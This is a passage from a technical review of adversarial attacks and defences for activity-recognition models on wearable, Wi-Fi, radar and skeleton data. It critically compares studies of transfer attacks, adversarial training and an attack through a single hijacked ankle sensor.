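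The defence also covers changes to statistics, while an attacker on a device changes the readings themselves. A budget on statistics allows some inputs that no sensor could produce. For example, if the statistics include a channel's mean and maximum, an attack that changes them separately can push the mean above the maximum. Training against these inputs may account for part of the lost clean accuracy. The budget also excludes some changes that a sensor attacker could easily make. For example, raising a window's highest reading by 0.1 and lowering its lowest by 0.1 widens its range by 0.2, twice the change to either reading.

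This matters particularly for partial-feature attacks. If a model takes raw readings, the sensor mask *B* marks exactly the inputs that a hijacked device controls. If it takes statistics, the attacker controls every statistic computed from his device, but only by changing the readings, and he has partial control over any statistic that combines several devices. The Adar data would allow only a crude test of this, since it comes from one accelerometer and one gyroscope rather than several devices on the body.

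Sah attacked the convolutional network on the raw signals but did not report defending it. In the plots, FGSM adds noise of constant size, whereas BIM follows the signal's shape more closely. A generator that has learned to imitate real data should also produce changes that follow the signal. A model trained only on FGSM noise may therefore learn to ignore jagged noise without becoming robust to smoother changes. This would be a sensor version of the failure of single-step training, but these experiments do not test for it.

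### Attacks prepared on other people

An attacker who prepares an attack in advance usually has no recordings from the eventual victim. In *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems*, the 2024 version of their transfer study, Sah and Ghasemzadeh examined how much this limits the attacker. They used MHealth and two other datasets. What they call the UCI dataset contains acceleration data from 30 people with a phone at the waist, and the Daily Log dataset contains acceleration data from seven people who carried a phone and a watch through their daily routine.

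The researchers randomly split the people in each dataset into two groups and trained a convolutional network on each group. They attacked one network, the source, and fed the altered windows of sensor data to the other, the target. In a separate experiment on MHealth, the source and target networks used sensors at different body positions. The 2024 version of the paper counts an untargeted attack as successful only if the target network labelled the window correctly before the attack. All targeted attacks aimed for the label "sitting".

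| Source and target | Target's accuracy on unaltered source windows | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people, MHealth | 81.4% | High | Very low |
| Different people, UCI | 62.4% | High | Very low |
| Different people, Daily Log | 34.1% | Lower | 0% |
| Wrist to chest | 23.6% | Up to over 90% | Up to 80% |
| Chest to ankle | 18.8% | 0–40% | Almost 0% |
| Ankle to wrist | 19.9% | Low | Almost 0% |

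In two of the three datasets, an attacker could therefore use strangers' data to make the model misclassify activities. Someone who wants to corrupt a patient's activity log could prepare the attack on public recordings. A customer who wants an insurer's model to output "running" would have a harder task, because targeted attacks did not transfer between people, but he could record himself instead. The tests also used only one target label, and "sitting" may be harder or easier to reach than "running".

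Sah and Ghasemzadeh recommend adapting a model to its user, both for accuracy and to protect it against transferred attacks. Their results only partly support this, because untargeted attacks transferred well between models trained on groups with no people in common. A model fitted to one wearer may differ more from the attacker's model than these models differed from each other, but the attacker can query the personal model and train a substitute on its outputs.

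These results can be applied to generators with some caution, because Sah and Ghasemzadeh moved finished examples to another network, whereas a generator works on the victim's own windows. If the attacker trained the generator directly on the victim's model, only the windows are new. If he trained it on a substitute, the model is new too. The experiments suggest that differences between people need not prevent an untargeted attack, but they do not give a success rate for either kind of generator.

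All of the target models were also undefended. With photographs, adversarial training made attacks prepared on an ordinary model almost harmless, and the same may hold for attacks transferred between people and body positions. If it does, adversarial training would be more useful against an attacker who has only public data than against one who has the model.

### Attacks prepared for another body position

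The results for body positions are harder to interpret. The tests fed complete altered wrist recordings to a chest model that recognised only about a quarter of unaltered wrist recordings, and the success rate of over 90% refers only to that quarter. The experiment corresponds to an attacker who has taken over the chest device and makes it send altered wrist data. It does not show whether a perturbation computed for the wrist would work when added to genuine chest readings.

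Each target model here used one device, and the attacker replaced all of the model's input, so this was also not a partial-feature attack on a combined model. If an attacker altered one device's readings in a model that combines three, genuine readings from the other two could counteract the altered ones.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh attribute the difference between positions to distance, since the wrist and chest are closer together than either is to the ankle. This is a guess, because it rests on three pairs, each tested in the direction shown. They also argue that attacks transfer better when two models have learned similar features, and that the target's accuracy on the source's windows indicates how similar these features are. The figures in the table fit that account poorly. Targeted attacks between the two MHealth groups failed, even though the model for one group recognised 81% of the other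 group's windows. The chest model recognised only 24% of the wrist windows, yet up to 80% of the targeted attacks worked. A comparison with random noise of the same size would help show whether the attacks steered the chest model towards sitting or whether it tends to give unfamiliar signals that label.

### Transfer between datasets and the size of the budget

When the attacker's data comes from another manufacturer's device, an attack must also work despite differences in hardware and processing. Sah and Ghasemzadeh tested this by creating adversarial examples against a model trained on one dataset and applying them to a model trained on another. The table gives the success rates of untargeted attacks on the second model. The scale runs from −1 to 1, so a perturbation budget of 0.1 is 5% of the full range and 0.9 is 45%.

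| Attack | UCI to MHealth, ε = 0.1 | UCI to MHealth, ε = 0.9 | Daily Log to UCI, ε = 0.1 | Daily Log to UCI, ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.1% | 36.2% | 11.8% | 82.5% |
| BIM | 0.2% | 25.8% | 7.1% | 55.1% |
| Saliency map | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.3% | 48.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 6.0% |

At ε = 0.1, attacks prepared on the UCI model had almost no effect on the MHealth model. The high success rates at ε = 0.9 come from changes that destroy much of the signal. Against the undefended UCI model itself, ε = 0.1 was enough for FGSM to fool the network on 74% of windows and BIM on 87%. An attacker with access to the model therefore needs far smaller changes than one who has to prepare the attack on a model trained on another dataset.

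The saliency map attack ranks the input values by their influence on the output and changes only a small share of them. It fooled the UCI source network on 52% of windows at ε = 0.1 and on 96% at ε = 0.9. It was also the most successful of all the attacks in the transfer from Daily Log to UCI at the small budget. Changing only a few values can therefore be very effective. But this attacker can see the whole window and pick the most vulnerable values anywhere in it, while someone who has hijacked the ankle device can change only the ankle values, whether or not they matter for that window. The results therefore support concern about partial-feature attacks, but they don't show how well such an attack would work.

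Attacks also transferred less well when people had recorded the data in daily life. When Sah and Ghasemzadeh tested transfer between types of classifier, BIM examples made for a neural network fooled a support vector classifier, which separates activities with a wide-margin boundary, on 85% of UCI windows but only 52% of Daily Log windows. Targeted attacks succeeded on 35% and 0.09%, respectively. Sah and Ghasemzadeh suggest that noise and the lack of preprocessing led the Daily Log classifiers to learn different rules. Whatever the cause, success rates from clean laboratory recordings may exaggerate how well a transferred attack would work on ordinary users.

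### When a direct attack is the weaker test

An adaptive test is normally more demanding than a static one, but it can fail if the attack is poor. Sah and Ghasemzadeh attacked a decision tree directly with methods designed for trees, and about 40% of the examples succeeded. When they replayed BIM examples made for a neural network on a decision tree trained on the same data, about 86% succeeded. Both attacks used a budget of 0.5.

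One of the direct methods searches for the nearest region of the input space that the tree labels differently. In principle, this search is exact, so it would do at least as well as a replayed attack with the same budget, because it would find every example that the replayed attack finds. The 40% therefore reflects a limitation of the search as Sah and Ghasemzadeh ran it, not the robustness of the tree.

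They also attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier by applying FGSM to a substitute model that imitates it. The resulting examples fooled six types of classifier on between 77% and 90% of windows, including 86% for the nearest-neighbour classifier. In the earlier work on Adar, Sah had found that this kind of classifier resisted examples made for a neural network better than the others tested. Its apparent robustness there was at least partly due to the examples being made for a different type of model.

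For adversarial training, the lesson is to report several attacks, both direct and replayed, and take the worst result for each window.

### Changes in timing and orientation

All the budgets so far limit how much each reading may change. This measure poorly describes some of the ways sensor signals vary. CySER's *Security of Time Series Machine Learning* (2025), a set of slides from a summer workshop, lists calibration errors, changes in a sensor's orientation, mismatched sampling and delays among the disturbances that occur without an attacker.

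Such disturbances can easily use up a small budget. If a strap slips and the sensor tilts by 12 degrees, gravity alone can shift the reading on a previously horizontal axis by about 2 m/s², or 0.1 on the earlier scale, where −1 to 1 stands for −20 to 20 m/s². A small delay can have a similar effect. If the arm swings twice a second and the scaled signal rises and falls by 0.5 around its mean, delaying the signal by one reading, a fiftieth of a second, changes some values by about 0.125. A model trained with a cap of 0.1 has no guarantee against this delay, although the movement is the same.

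*Dynamic time warping* measures the distance between two signals after aligning them in time. It may match one reading with several in the other signal, as long as the order stays the same, and adds up the differences between matched readings. For signals *a* and *b*, the algorithm fills a grid from the first pair of readings to the last:

$$D(i,j) = |a_i-b_j| + \min\{D(i-1,j),\,D(i,j-1),\,D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

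The final cell contains the distance. The signals (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) differ by 1 at two positions, so their L∞ distance is 1. After alignment, the peaks match, as do the zeros before and after them, so the distance is 0.

*Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (2022) bases its approach to adversarial examples on this distance. A budget on the distance permits the shifted peak above, which a cap of 0.1 on each reading forbids. Adding 0.1 to every reading of a flat signal with 128 readings stays within the cap but produces a warping distance of 12.8. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids, so adversarial training under one gives no guarantee under the other.

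The practical gap may be smaller for simple delays than for uneven stretching. A system that cuts a continuous stream into windows starts them at arbitrary points in a step or an arm swing, so ordinary training already includes the same movement with many different delays. It includes fewer examples of uneven stretching within a window, which a generator could learn to produce and a hijacked device could transmit.

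### Ensembles as a comparison

*WearGuard* (2025), on defending wearable models, appeared at a workshop on wearable systems that November. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Self-Supervised Human Activity Recognition* (2025) includes an adversarial evaluation on four public datasets, but none of its models were trained on attacked data, so it offers a comparison for adversarial training rather than another test of it.

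The method starts with 50 separately trained networks. Each network first learns from unlabelled windows by predicting which distortions, such as noise, rotation or time-warping, the software has applied. It then learns to recognise the activities from only 50 labelled windows per activity. Finally, a single network learns to reproduce the average prediction of the 50 networks and how much their predictions differ. This last step, called distillation, produces a model that needs about as much computation to run as one ordinary network.

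The test attack was FGSM with ε = 0.1. The table gives accuracy on clean windows, then accuracy under attack, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Single network | Ensemble of 50 | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHAR (phones and watches) | 67.8% → 37.3% | 82.1% → 71.0% | 82.6% → 63.1% |
| UCI (phone at the waist) | 85.0% → 35.8% | 89.1% → 62.4% | 87.1% → 61.1% |
| MotionSense (phone in a pocket) | 83.6% → 26.4% | 87.7% → 58.8% | 86.4% → 59.3% |
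| PAMAP2 (wrist sensor only) | 59.2% → 27.2% | 57.5% → 49.9% | 58.4% → 45.1% |

The distilled network was far more accurate under attack than the single network on every dataset, and it lost no appreciable clean accuracy. On HHAR, part of this advantage comes from its higher clean accuracy. On PAMAP2, where clean accuracy was about the same, the gain under attack was still 18 points. The 13-point loss in Adar therefore seems less likely to be an unavoidable result of making a model robust. However, the studies use different inputs and attacks, and testing with FGSM does not show whether the ensemble's gain would hold under a stronger attack.

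If the adversarial examples were generated from the single network's gradients, the figures for the ensemble and the distilled network measure only resistance to transferred attacks. The method also resembles defensive distillation, which appeared robust until Carlini and Wagner adapted their attack. The newer method may avoid the same flaw because it lowers the temperature, the setting that softens the networks' outputs, during training. A direct attack with many steps and random restarts would show whether the method is robust.

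The distillation study's budget of 0.1 is also not comparable with the transfer study's 0.1, because the distillation study scales the data so that the average standard deviation is 1. An acceleration channel with a standard deviation of 4 m/s² would then have a budget of 0.4 m/s², compared with 2 m/s² on the scale from −1 to 1 used above. The distillation study calls the perturbation heavy because it badly disrupts the single network, but it is quite small in physical terms.

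The researchers ran all their experiments, including the training of 50 networks, on one Nvidia GeForce RTX 3050, an inexpensive graphics card. They do not compare the computation required with that of adversarial training. For models this small, even seven-step PGD training should be practical, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle to adversarial training. The loss of clean accuracy in Adar is a more serious obstacle.

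### Which attacks the experiments cover

The next table lists the accuracies from Adar and the distillation study. The figures for the adversarially trained network assume that Sah and Ghasemzadeh reported percentage points. "Unclear" means the reported results are not enough to determine the entry. The last two rows show the combinations that matter most for the two attacks.

| Model and study | Training attack | Test attack | Budget | Static or adaptive | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
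|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics network, Sah and Ghasemzadeh | None | Gradient | Unclear | Adaptive | 95.1% | 3.4% |
| The same, adversarially trained | Gradient, type unclear | Gradient, type unclear | Unclear | Unclear | About 82% | About 52% |
| Convolutional network, Sah and Ghasemzadeh | None | Gradient | Unclear | Adaptive | 93.1% | 16.8% |
| Single network, *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* | None | FGSM | 0.1 standard deviations | Unclear | 59–85% | 26–37% |
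| Distilled network, *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* | None | FGSM | 0.1 standard deviations | Unclear | 58–87% | 45–63% |
| Adversarially trained activity model | Gradient | Generator-based | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Adversarially trained activity model | Gradient | One device | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Only one row reports an adversarially trained model, which takes statistics as input. Its results show that training on attacked data can help against gradient attacks but considerably lowers accuracy on clean data.

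Researchers could fill the empty rows with data they already have. They could train an MHealth model on all 23 raw channels with PGD, then attack it on the same test people. The attacks would be fresh PGD examples, a generator capped at the same ε, and a generator that controls only the ankle sensor. Training the generators against the defended model would make the test adaptive. The ankle attack would need two versions, one with the cap used in training and one that allows the full sensor range.

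## Adversarial training tested on Wi-Fi, radar and skeleton data

Researchers have tested adversarial training on systems that recognise activities without a device on the body, using more attacks than in Adar. One Wi-Fi experiment confines the attack to a single antenna.

### Recognising activity at a distance

A Wi-Fi receiver continually estimates how the surroundings have altered the transmitter's signal. These estimates, called channel state information, change when a person moves, because the body reflects and blocks radio waves. The receiver measures each of the signal's many narrow frequency bands, or subcarriers, for every pair of antennas. *SecureSense* (Yang, Zou and Xie, 2022) used recordings of 114 subcarriers on three antenna pairs at 500 moments, so each recording contains 171,000 signal strengths, about 15 times as many values as an MHealth window.

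Radar sends out its own signal and measures the reflections, whose frequency shifts with the speed of each body part. A skeleton-based system tracks a person's joints and passes their coordinates in every frame to a classifier.

Malware on a Wi-Fi receiver could rewrite any of the measurements. An attacker with only a transmitter has less precise control. *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation* describes an attack that slightly alters the pilot symbols, the known part of each packet from which the receiver estimates the channel. It still succeeded in 90.47% of attempts against activity recognition. *IS WARS* (2021) describes interference attacks that use signals from other wireless protocols, such as Bluetooth. A metal reflector can change radar returns. In the skeleton experiments below, the attacker changes the joint coordinates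 directly.

The attacker may also be the person being observed. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) presents such an attack as a way to avoid monitoring.

### SecureSense and the bimodal attack

Yang and colleagues recorded six activities, including falling down, 400 times each. They attacked a convolutional network with FGSM and with random Gaussian noise of strength τ, which requires no knowledge of the model. Their "bimodal" attack applies FGSM and then adds the noise.

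SecureSense is a variant of adversarial training. For each recording, it generates an FGSM version and a noisy version, and the network predicts activity probabilities for all three. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce}(x,y) + \tfrac{1}{3}\left[D(p\,\|\,\bar p) + D(p_{\text{FGSM}}\,\|\,\bar p) + D(p_{\text{noise}}\,\|\,\bar p)\right]$$

The first term is the usual loss on the clean recording. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and p̄ is the average of the three predictions. Suppose there are two activities and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean recording, 0.5 under FGSM and 0.7 under noise. The average is 0.7 and the second term is about 0.07. The second term would be zero if all three predictions agreed, even on the wrong activity, so only the first term trains the network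 to predict the correct label. Yang and colleagues argue that this is easier to optimise than requiring the correct label for every attacked version, as ordinary adversarial training does. Training takes about three times as long as without a defence.

The table gives accuracy on the activity data. The three ordinary versions of adversarial training differ in the inputs they train on.

| Training | Clean | Noise, τ = 0.5 | Noise, τ = 2 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | Bimodal, highest level |
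|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.6% | 91.3% | 51.9% | 35.6% | 4.5% | 15.9% |
| Clean and noise | 93.9% | 94.7% | 92.4% | 28.0% | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| Clean and FGSM | 98.1% | 68.9% | 44.3% | 93.9% | 58.3% | 36.7% |
| Noise and FGSM | 91.7% | 93.9% | 93.9% | 86.7% | 61.7% | 66.3% |
| SecureSense | 98.1% | 99.6% | 95.8% | 98.5% | 80.3% | 84.5% |

These results show how a defence can depend on the attack used in training. Training on noise gave almost no protection against FGSM, and training on FGSM made the network less accurate under strong noise than it was with no defence. This does not contradict the guarantee for attacks within the budget, because strong noise exceeds that budget. If the noise at τ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.5, more than half of the values change by over 0.3, the largest FGSM budget in the test.

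SecureSense did much better than the ordinary versions, but its test attacks were close to its training attacks. The test attacks were FGSM and noise at various strengths, and a bimodal attack that added the two together. At the highest level, the bimodal attack harmed both the undefended network and SecureSense less than FGSM alone did, although Yang and colleagues call it harder to defend against. The added noise probably undid some of the carefully chosen FGSM changes.

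In another test, the attack strengths were drawn at random, separately for training and testing. The exact test strengths were new, but they came from the same ranges as the training strengths. SecureSense reached 92.8% under the bimodal attack, against 77.5% for the best ordinary version. The results for the ordinary versions need caution because some labels may be mixed up. The combination of noise and FGSM averaged 93.3% under noise in the main comparison but only 36.7% in this one.

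Yang and colleagues did not test an iterative attack such as PGD. The network trained on clean and FGSM inputs classified 98.5% of recordings correctly under FGSM at ε = 0.05, slightly more than without an attack. SecureSense was also slightly more accurate under attack. The difference is only a few recordings, but it could be a sign of gradient masking.

### An attack through one antenna

Yang and colleagues also restricted FGSM to one subcarrier or one antenna, which is the sensor mask *B* applied to Wi-Fi. They tested this only on a related task, identifying 12 people by their gait. The table gives accuracy at ε = 0.3.

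| Part of the input under attack | No defence | SecureSense |
|---|---|---|
| One subcarrier | 90.3% | 95.8% |
| One antenna | 49.5% | 82.4% |
| Everything | 4.6% | 62.6% |

A single subcarrier supplies less than 1% of the values, and changing it had almost no effect on either network. Changing the values from one antenna, a third of the total, lowered the undefended network's accuracy by 41 percentage points and SecureSense's by 13. Training on attacks against the whole input therefore helped against an attack on part of it, as the theory predicts when both attacks have the same cap.

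Ordinary adversarial training helped less. Under the antenna attack, the network trained on noise and FGSM was 68.5% accurate at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.05 and 0.1, however, it was slightly less accurate than the undefended network, partly because it was already less accurate on clean data.

The cap gives this attacker less freedom than a real hijacker would have, but he may have more information because he sees the other antennas' measurements.

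### Stronger attacks on Wi-Fi models

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, used a far stronger attack called APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They ran it for 200 steps from ten starting points. They tested five types of network on two activity datasets, NTU-Fi, recorded in a laboratory, and CSI-Bench, recorded in everyday environments with various commercial devices.

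Their budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation relative to that of the signal. The limit was 10% (20 dB) during adversarial training and 32% (10 dB) in the test.

| Dataset and task | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NTU-Fi, activities | 95.2% | 36.3% |
| CSI-Bench, activities | 84.4% | 9.0% |
| NTU-Fi, identity | 95.8% | 99.9% |
| CSI-Bench, identity | 97.6% | 98.5% |

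Activity recognition remained vulnerable, especially on the realistic dataset. The networks varied widely around the NTU-Fi average, with a standard deviation of 41 points, so some must have stayed largely robust while others failed almost completely.

The test allowed changes about three times as large as the training budget, so the results show how little protection may remain beyond that budget, even when the attack method is the same. They do not show that adversarial training fails within it. The near-perfect results for identity are less impressive than they look, because the attacker had to produce a particular wrong identity, whereas any wrong activity was enough in the other test. Robust accuracy for identity is also higher than clean accuracy, so it cannot be the share of all recordings that the model labelled correctly. It may instead count every recording on which the attacker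 failed to produce the chosen identity.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) obtained better results for hand gestures in *Evasion Attacks and Countermeasures in Deep Learning-Based Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition*. After adversarial training, attack success rates were as low as 6% for FGSM and 15.9% for PGD, but still at least 45.6% for DeepFool, which searches for the nearest boundary between two labels. They warn that adversarial training may fail against attack methods not used in training. The DeepFool result is consistent with that warning, though a difference in perturbation size could also explain part of the gap.

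Yin and colleagues also tested attacks by someone without access to the model, including universal perturbations, which add the same change to every input. Adversarial training cut their success rate to around 2% in the best case. A universal perturbation is the simplest attack that someone can prepare in advance, equivalent to a generator that produces the same output for every input. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes found that universal perturbations succeeded against undefended activity models on 59% of inputs for NTU-Fi and 72% for CSI-Bench at the 10 dB budget. Yin and colleagues' gesture results are therefore encouraging, but a trained generator can adapt its output to each window and may be harder to stop.

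Both studies compared adversarial training with randomised smoothing, in which the model classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most frequent label. Neither defence was consistently better. For gestures, smoothing cut the success rate of the DeepFool attack to 13.8%, but the PGD attack's was still 29.1%. In the benchmark, smoothing's robust accuracy was 28.6% on NTU-Fi activities, which was worse than adversarial training, and 22.5% on CSI-Bench, which was better.

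Research has also exposed weaknesses in radar-based recognition. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) traces attacks on wireless activity recognition back to a study of Doppler sensors that preceded much of the work on Wi-Fi. *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (2026) presents a defence for millimetre-wave radar against an attacker who corrupts the labels in the training data. Success against corrupted labels would not show that adversarial training works, because adversarial training is meant to protect against altered inputs.

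### BEAT and natural motion

In skeleton data, bones keep their length and joints move smoothly, so many numerically small perturbations are physically implausible. *Defending Black-Box Skeleton-Based Human Activity Classifiers* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact in a defence called BEAT. Instead of training only on the most harmful example that one attack finds, BEAT samples altered motions around each original, favouring those with similar bone lengths, positions, velocities and accelerations. It leaves the existing classifier unchanged, attaches five small networks that each correct the classifier's output, and averages the five results to make the final prediction.

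Wang and colleagues tested BEAT on three datasets, with four classifiers on each. They compared it with standard adversarial training against SMART, an iterative attack for skeleton data, which ran for 20 steps per training example. In testing, they ran SMART for 1,000 steps on all three datasets. They also ran a second attack, CIASA, for 1,000 steps on HDM05 and 100 steps on the other two. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the four classifiers.

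| Dataset | Test attack | No defence | Trained against SMART | BEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDM05 | SMART | 90–100% | 69–97% | 20–65% |
| HDM05 | CIASA | 91–100% | 80–97% | 20–66% |
| NTU60 | SMART | 100% | 100% | 32–73% |
| NTU60 | CIASA | 97–100% | 54–87% | 34–71% |
| NTU120 | SMART | 99–100% | 99–100% | 42–86% |
| NTU120 | CIASA | 98–99% | 64–95% | 37–78% |

On the two larger datasets, training against 20 steps of SMART gave practically no protection against 1,000 steps of the same attack, but some protection against CIASA, which was not used in training. The test perturbations may also have been larger than those in training, since Wang and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.005 but ran the test attacks with their default settings. When they raised the budget for TRADES, another form of adversarial training, its robustness improved but its accuracy on clean data fell.

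BEAT kept clean accuracy within one percentage point of the undefended classifiers, but its sampling of natural motion explains only part of its robustness. On NTU60, the SMART attack succeeded 96.4% of the time against BEAT with one attached network and 40.1% with five. Attaching five networks to a classifier defended with TRADES lowered the attack's success rate to 59.0%, so averaging over networks accounts for much of the gain and the sampling for roughly another 19 points.

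The tests were adaptive, because the attacks targeted the whole defended model. To check further for gradient masking, Wang and colleagues averaged the gradient over several nearby inputs, which raised SMART's success by at most 3.5 points. Masking may still play a part, because they attribute some of the robustness to the gradient shrinking towards zero as they attach more networks, and averaging cannot restore a gradient that has vanished. BASAR, an attack that uses only the output labels, does not need gradients. It had to make larger changes against BEAT, but often only modestly larger ones. On HDM05, the average displacement of the joints rose by 6% to 40%, a much smaller improvement in robustness than the fall in SMART's success suggests.

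CIASA uses a generative adversarial network, but it optimises each motion over many steps, so it is not a generator-based attack in the sense used here. Wang and colleagues did not test a generator-based attack. They estimated that 1,000 steps of CIASA on the larger datasets would take about two months on one graphics card.

### How far the results apply to body-worn sensors

The warnings about weak training attacks should also apply to body-worn sensors, since the same training loop and gradient attacks can be used on them. The success rates are harder to generalise to them. If each value can change by the same maximum amount, an attacker can combine 171,000 small changes in a SecureSense recording and 11,500 in an MHealth window, but robustness also depends on what the model has learned from those values. In the Wi-Fi benchmark, a simple network with very many parameters was more robust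 on average than several more complex designs.

The harm from losing one input also depends on how closely it correlates with the others. Neighbouring subcarriers record much the same movement, so a model can tolerate a false reading on one of them. Ankle and chest sensors overlap less, and the single-device models on MHealth showed that some activities are hard to recognise from one position. Losing the ankle data may therefore do more harm than losing a subcarrier, even though the model can still use two other devices.

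Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also tested attacks whose changes had to follow the natural correlations across time, subcarriers and antennas. This restriction reduced the attacks' average success against undefended activity models from 53.5% to 27.1% on NTU-Fi and from 75.4% to 19.3% on CSI-Bench. A similar restriction is reasonable to assume for an attacker who physically shakes a wearable sensor, but not for one who has hacked the sensor.

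The largest difference is in which parts of the input an attacker can take over separately. The antennas of one Wi-Fi receiver usually share a circuit board, and a single tracking system usually supplies all the joints of a skeleton, so malware in either would probably control the whole input. A watch and an ankle sensor have separate electronics, so an attacker can take over one without the other. The antenna experiment imitates this division of the input, but a closer match would be a model that combines independent sources, where the attacker can send any value in one source's range.

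## Demonstrated attacks through a single hijacked sensor

Kurniawan and colleagues designed their 2022 attack for someone who has hijacked only the ankle device in MHealth and can read and change its data but cannot see data from the other devices. *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a December preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes an attack that changes data from one type of sensor at a time but assumes the attacker can see all the data. In both experiments, the attacker could usually make the model output the wrong label they had chosen, but neither model had a defence.

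### A generator that sees only the ankle data

A hijacked device has to alter each reading before sending it. The generator *G* therefore works only with the ankle readings up to the current moment *t*:

$$x'_t = x_t + B \circ G(B \circ x_0, \ldots, B \circ x_t)$$

Here *x*<sub>t</sub> contains all 23 readings at that moment, and the sensor mask *B* equals 1 for the nine ankle channels. A gradient attack on a ten-second window cannot run this way, because the best change to an early reading depends on later readings that do not exist yet.

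The difficulty lies in training the generator. The target model's loss depends on all 23 channels, and the attacker has only nine. Kurniawan and colleagues fill the gap with an estimator, a network that guesses the 14 chest and wrist channels from the ankle data. The attack has four steps:

1. Train the estimator on people other than the victims. A second network learns to tell its guesses from real recordings, and the estimator learns to fool that network.
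2. Record the victim's ankle data and let the estimator fill in the missing channels of each window.
3. Add the generator's changes to the ankle channels of these completed windows, feed them to a copy of the target model, and adjust the generator to lower the loss for the desired label.
4. During the attack, run only the generator.

With *x̂* for a completed window and *C* for the desired label, step 3 minimises

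$$\mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta,\; \hat{x} + B \circ G(\hat{x}),\; C)\right]$$

This step uses the target model's gradients, so the attack needs white-box access. Unlike AdvGAN, the attack has no second network that rewards the generator for realistic changes.

The estimator represents what an attacker knows about how the chest and wrist move when the ankle moves. Kurniawan and colleagues trained one estimator on five people and another on three, none of them victims. In a third version, which they call full knowledge, they trained the generator on the victims' real chest and wrist readings, but still gave it only ankle data during the attack.

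### How often the ankle attack worked

The attacks targeted the long short-term memory network trained on eight people, and the other two people in MHealth were the victims. Kurniawan and colleagues measured the share of moments at which the model output the attacker's chosen activity. When the attacker had full knowledge, every attempt to turn arm raises into knee bends succeeded. Turning jogging into running was much harder, even though the two activities are similar. For the hardest pair, more than half of the attempts still succeeded.

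Attacks succeeded less often as the attacker's knowledge became less accurate. The estimator's average error over the twelve activities rose from 22.3 when it learned from five people to 30.1 when it learned from three. The largest increase was for running, from 20.0 to 35.6. With the three-person estimator, most attempts to turn arm raises into jogging or jumping failed, but turning them into walking still usually worked. A real attacker would not be limited to three or five people, and could buy the same devices and record many more.

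Other features of the design favoured the attacker. Kurniawan and colleagues attacked only through the ankle device, the most informative of the three. A model using only that device recognised at least 88% of the windows of every activity, a level that neither the wrist model nor the chest model reached. The researchers also trained the generator on the victims' own recordings, which for most activities last about one minute per victim, and they describe no separate recordings for the test. The experiment shows that the attack is possible, but some of its success may come from fitting those recordings, so the success rates may not hold for new ones.

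The size of the changes is also uncertain, because Kurniawan and colleagues set ε to 0.3 without stating the scale. If −1 to 1 stood for −20 to 20 m/s², as in the earlier examples, 0.3 would be 6 m/s²; in unscaled units it would be only 0.3 m/s². The estimator's reported errors, which are squared errors summed over the 14 guessed channels, range from 19 to 36. On a scale from −1 to 1, always guessing zero could never give an error above 14. So either the readings had a wider scale, which would make 0.3 a fairly small change, or the estimator did worse than always guessing zero.

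### Why one device can outweigh two

To see which channels produced the wrong labels, Kurniawan and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input *x*⁰ to the actual input *x* and averages the gradient along the way. The contribution of input value *i* to the score *f*<sub>j</sub> for activity *j* is

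$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x^0_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_j\left(x^0+\alpha(x-x^0)\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The contributions add up to the difference between the scores at the input and at the baseline.

Suppose the score for walking is an ankle value times a wrist value, and the baseline is zero for both. With an ankle value of −2 and a wrist value of 3, the score is −6, and each value contributes −3. If the attacker changes the ankle value to 2, the score becomes 6 and each contributes 3. The wrist now counts in favour of walking, although its reading has not changed.

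Kurniawan and colleagues found this pattern in some of the successful attacks, where channels from the chest and wrist contributed strongly to the false label. An attacker who relies on it must know roughly what the other devices are measuring. In the example, if the wrist value were −3, the same change at the ankle would lower the score for walking from 6 to −6. This explains why many attacks failed with the three-person estimator.

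In the attack that turned arm raises into walking, by contrast, the ankle channels made the largest contributions when the attacker used the three-person estimator. He controlled those channels, so he could push the output towards walking by changing them alone, and his poor knowledge of the chest and wrist mattered little.

On unaltered data, channels from several devices contributed to the classification of every activity, so the model had not simply learned to rely on the ankle. One device could still determine the answer even though the model used all three. The model labelled the generator's inputs as walking, but the channel contributions looked very different from those for real walking data. Kurniawan and colleagues caution that a generator trained to stay close to real walking data might avoid this difference.

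The numerical contributions depend on the baseline, which the 2022 experiments do not specify, and averaging over many windows can hide differences between windows. The analysis is therefore better evidence for the two ways of attacking than for an exact ranking of sensors.

Adversarial training could in principle make both attacks harder, since each needs the model to react strongly to changes in the ankle data. Kurniawan and colleagues suggested it as a remedy but did not test it, remarking that its robustness against such attacks "has not yet been discussed". Kurniawan's doctoral thesis, *Network Forensics of Ransomware and Sensor Integrity in Machine Learning* (2024), repeats this remark and then develops a method for detecting hijacked sensors instead.

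### Attacking each type of sensor separately

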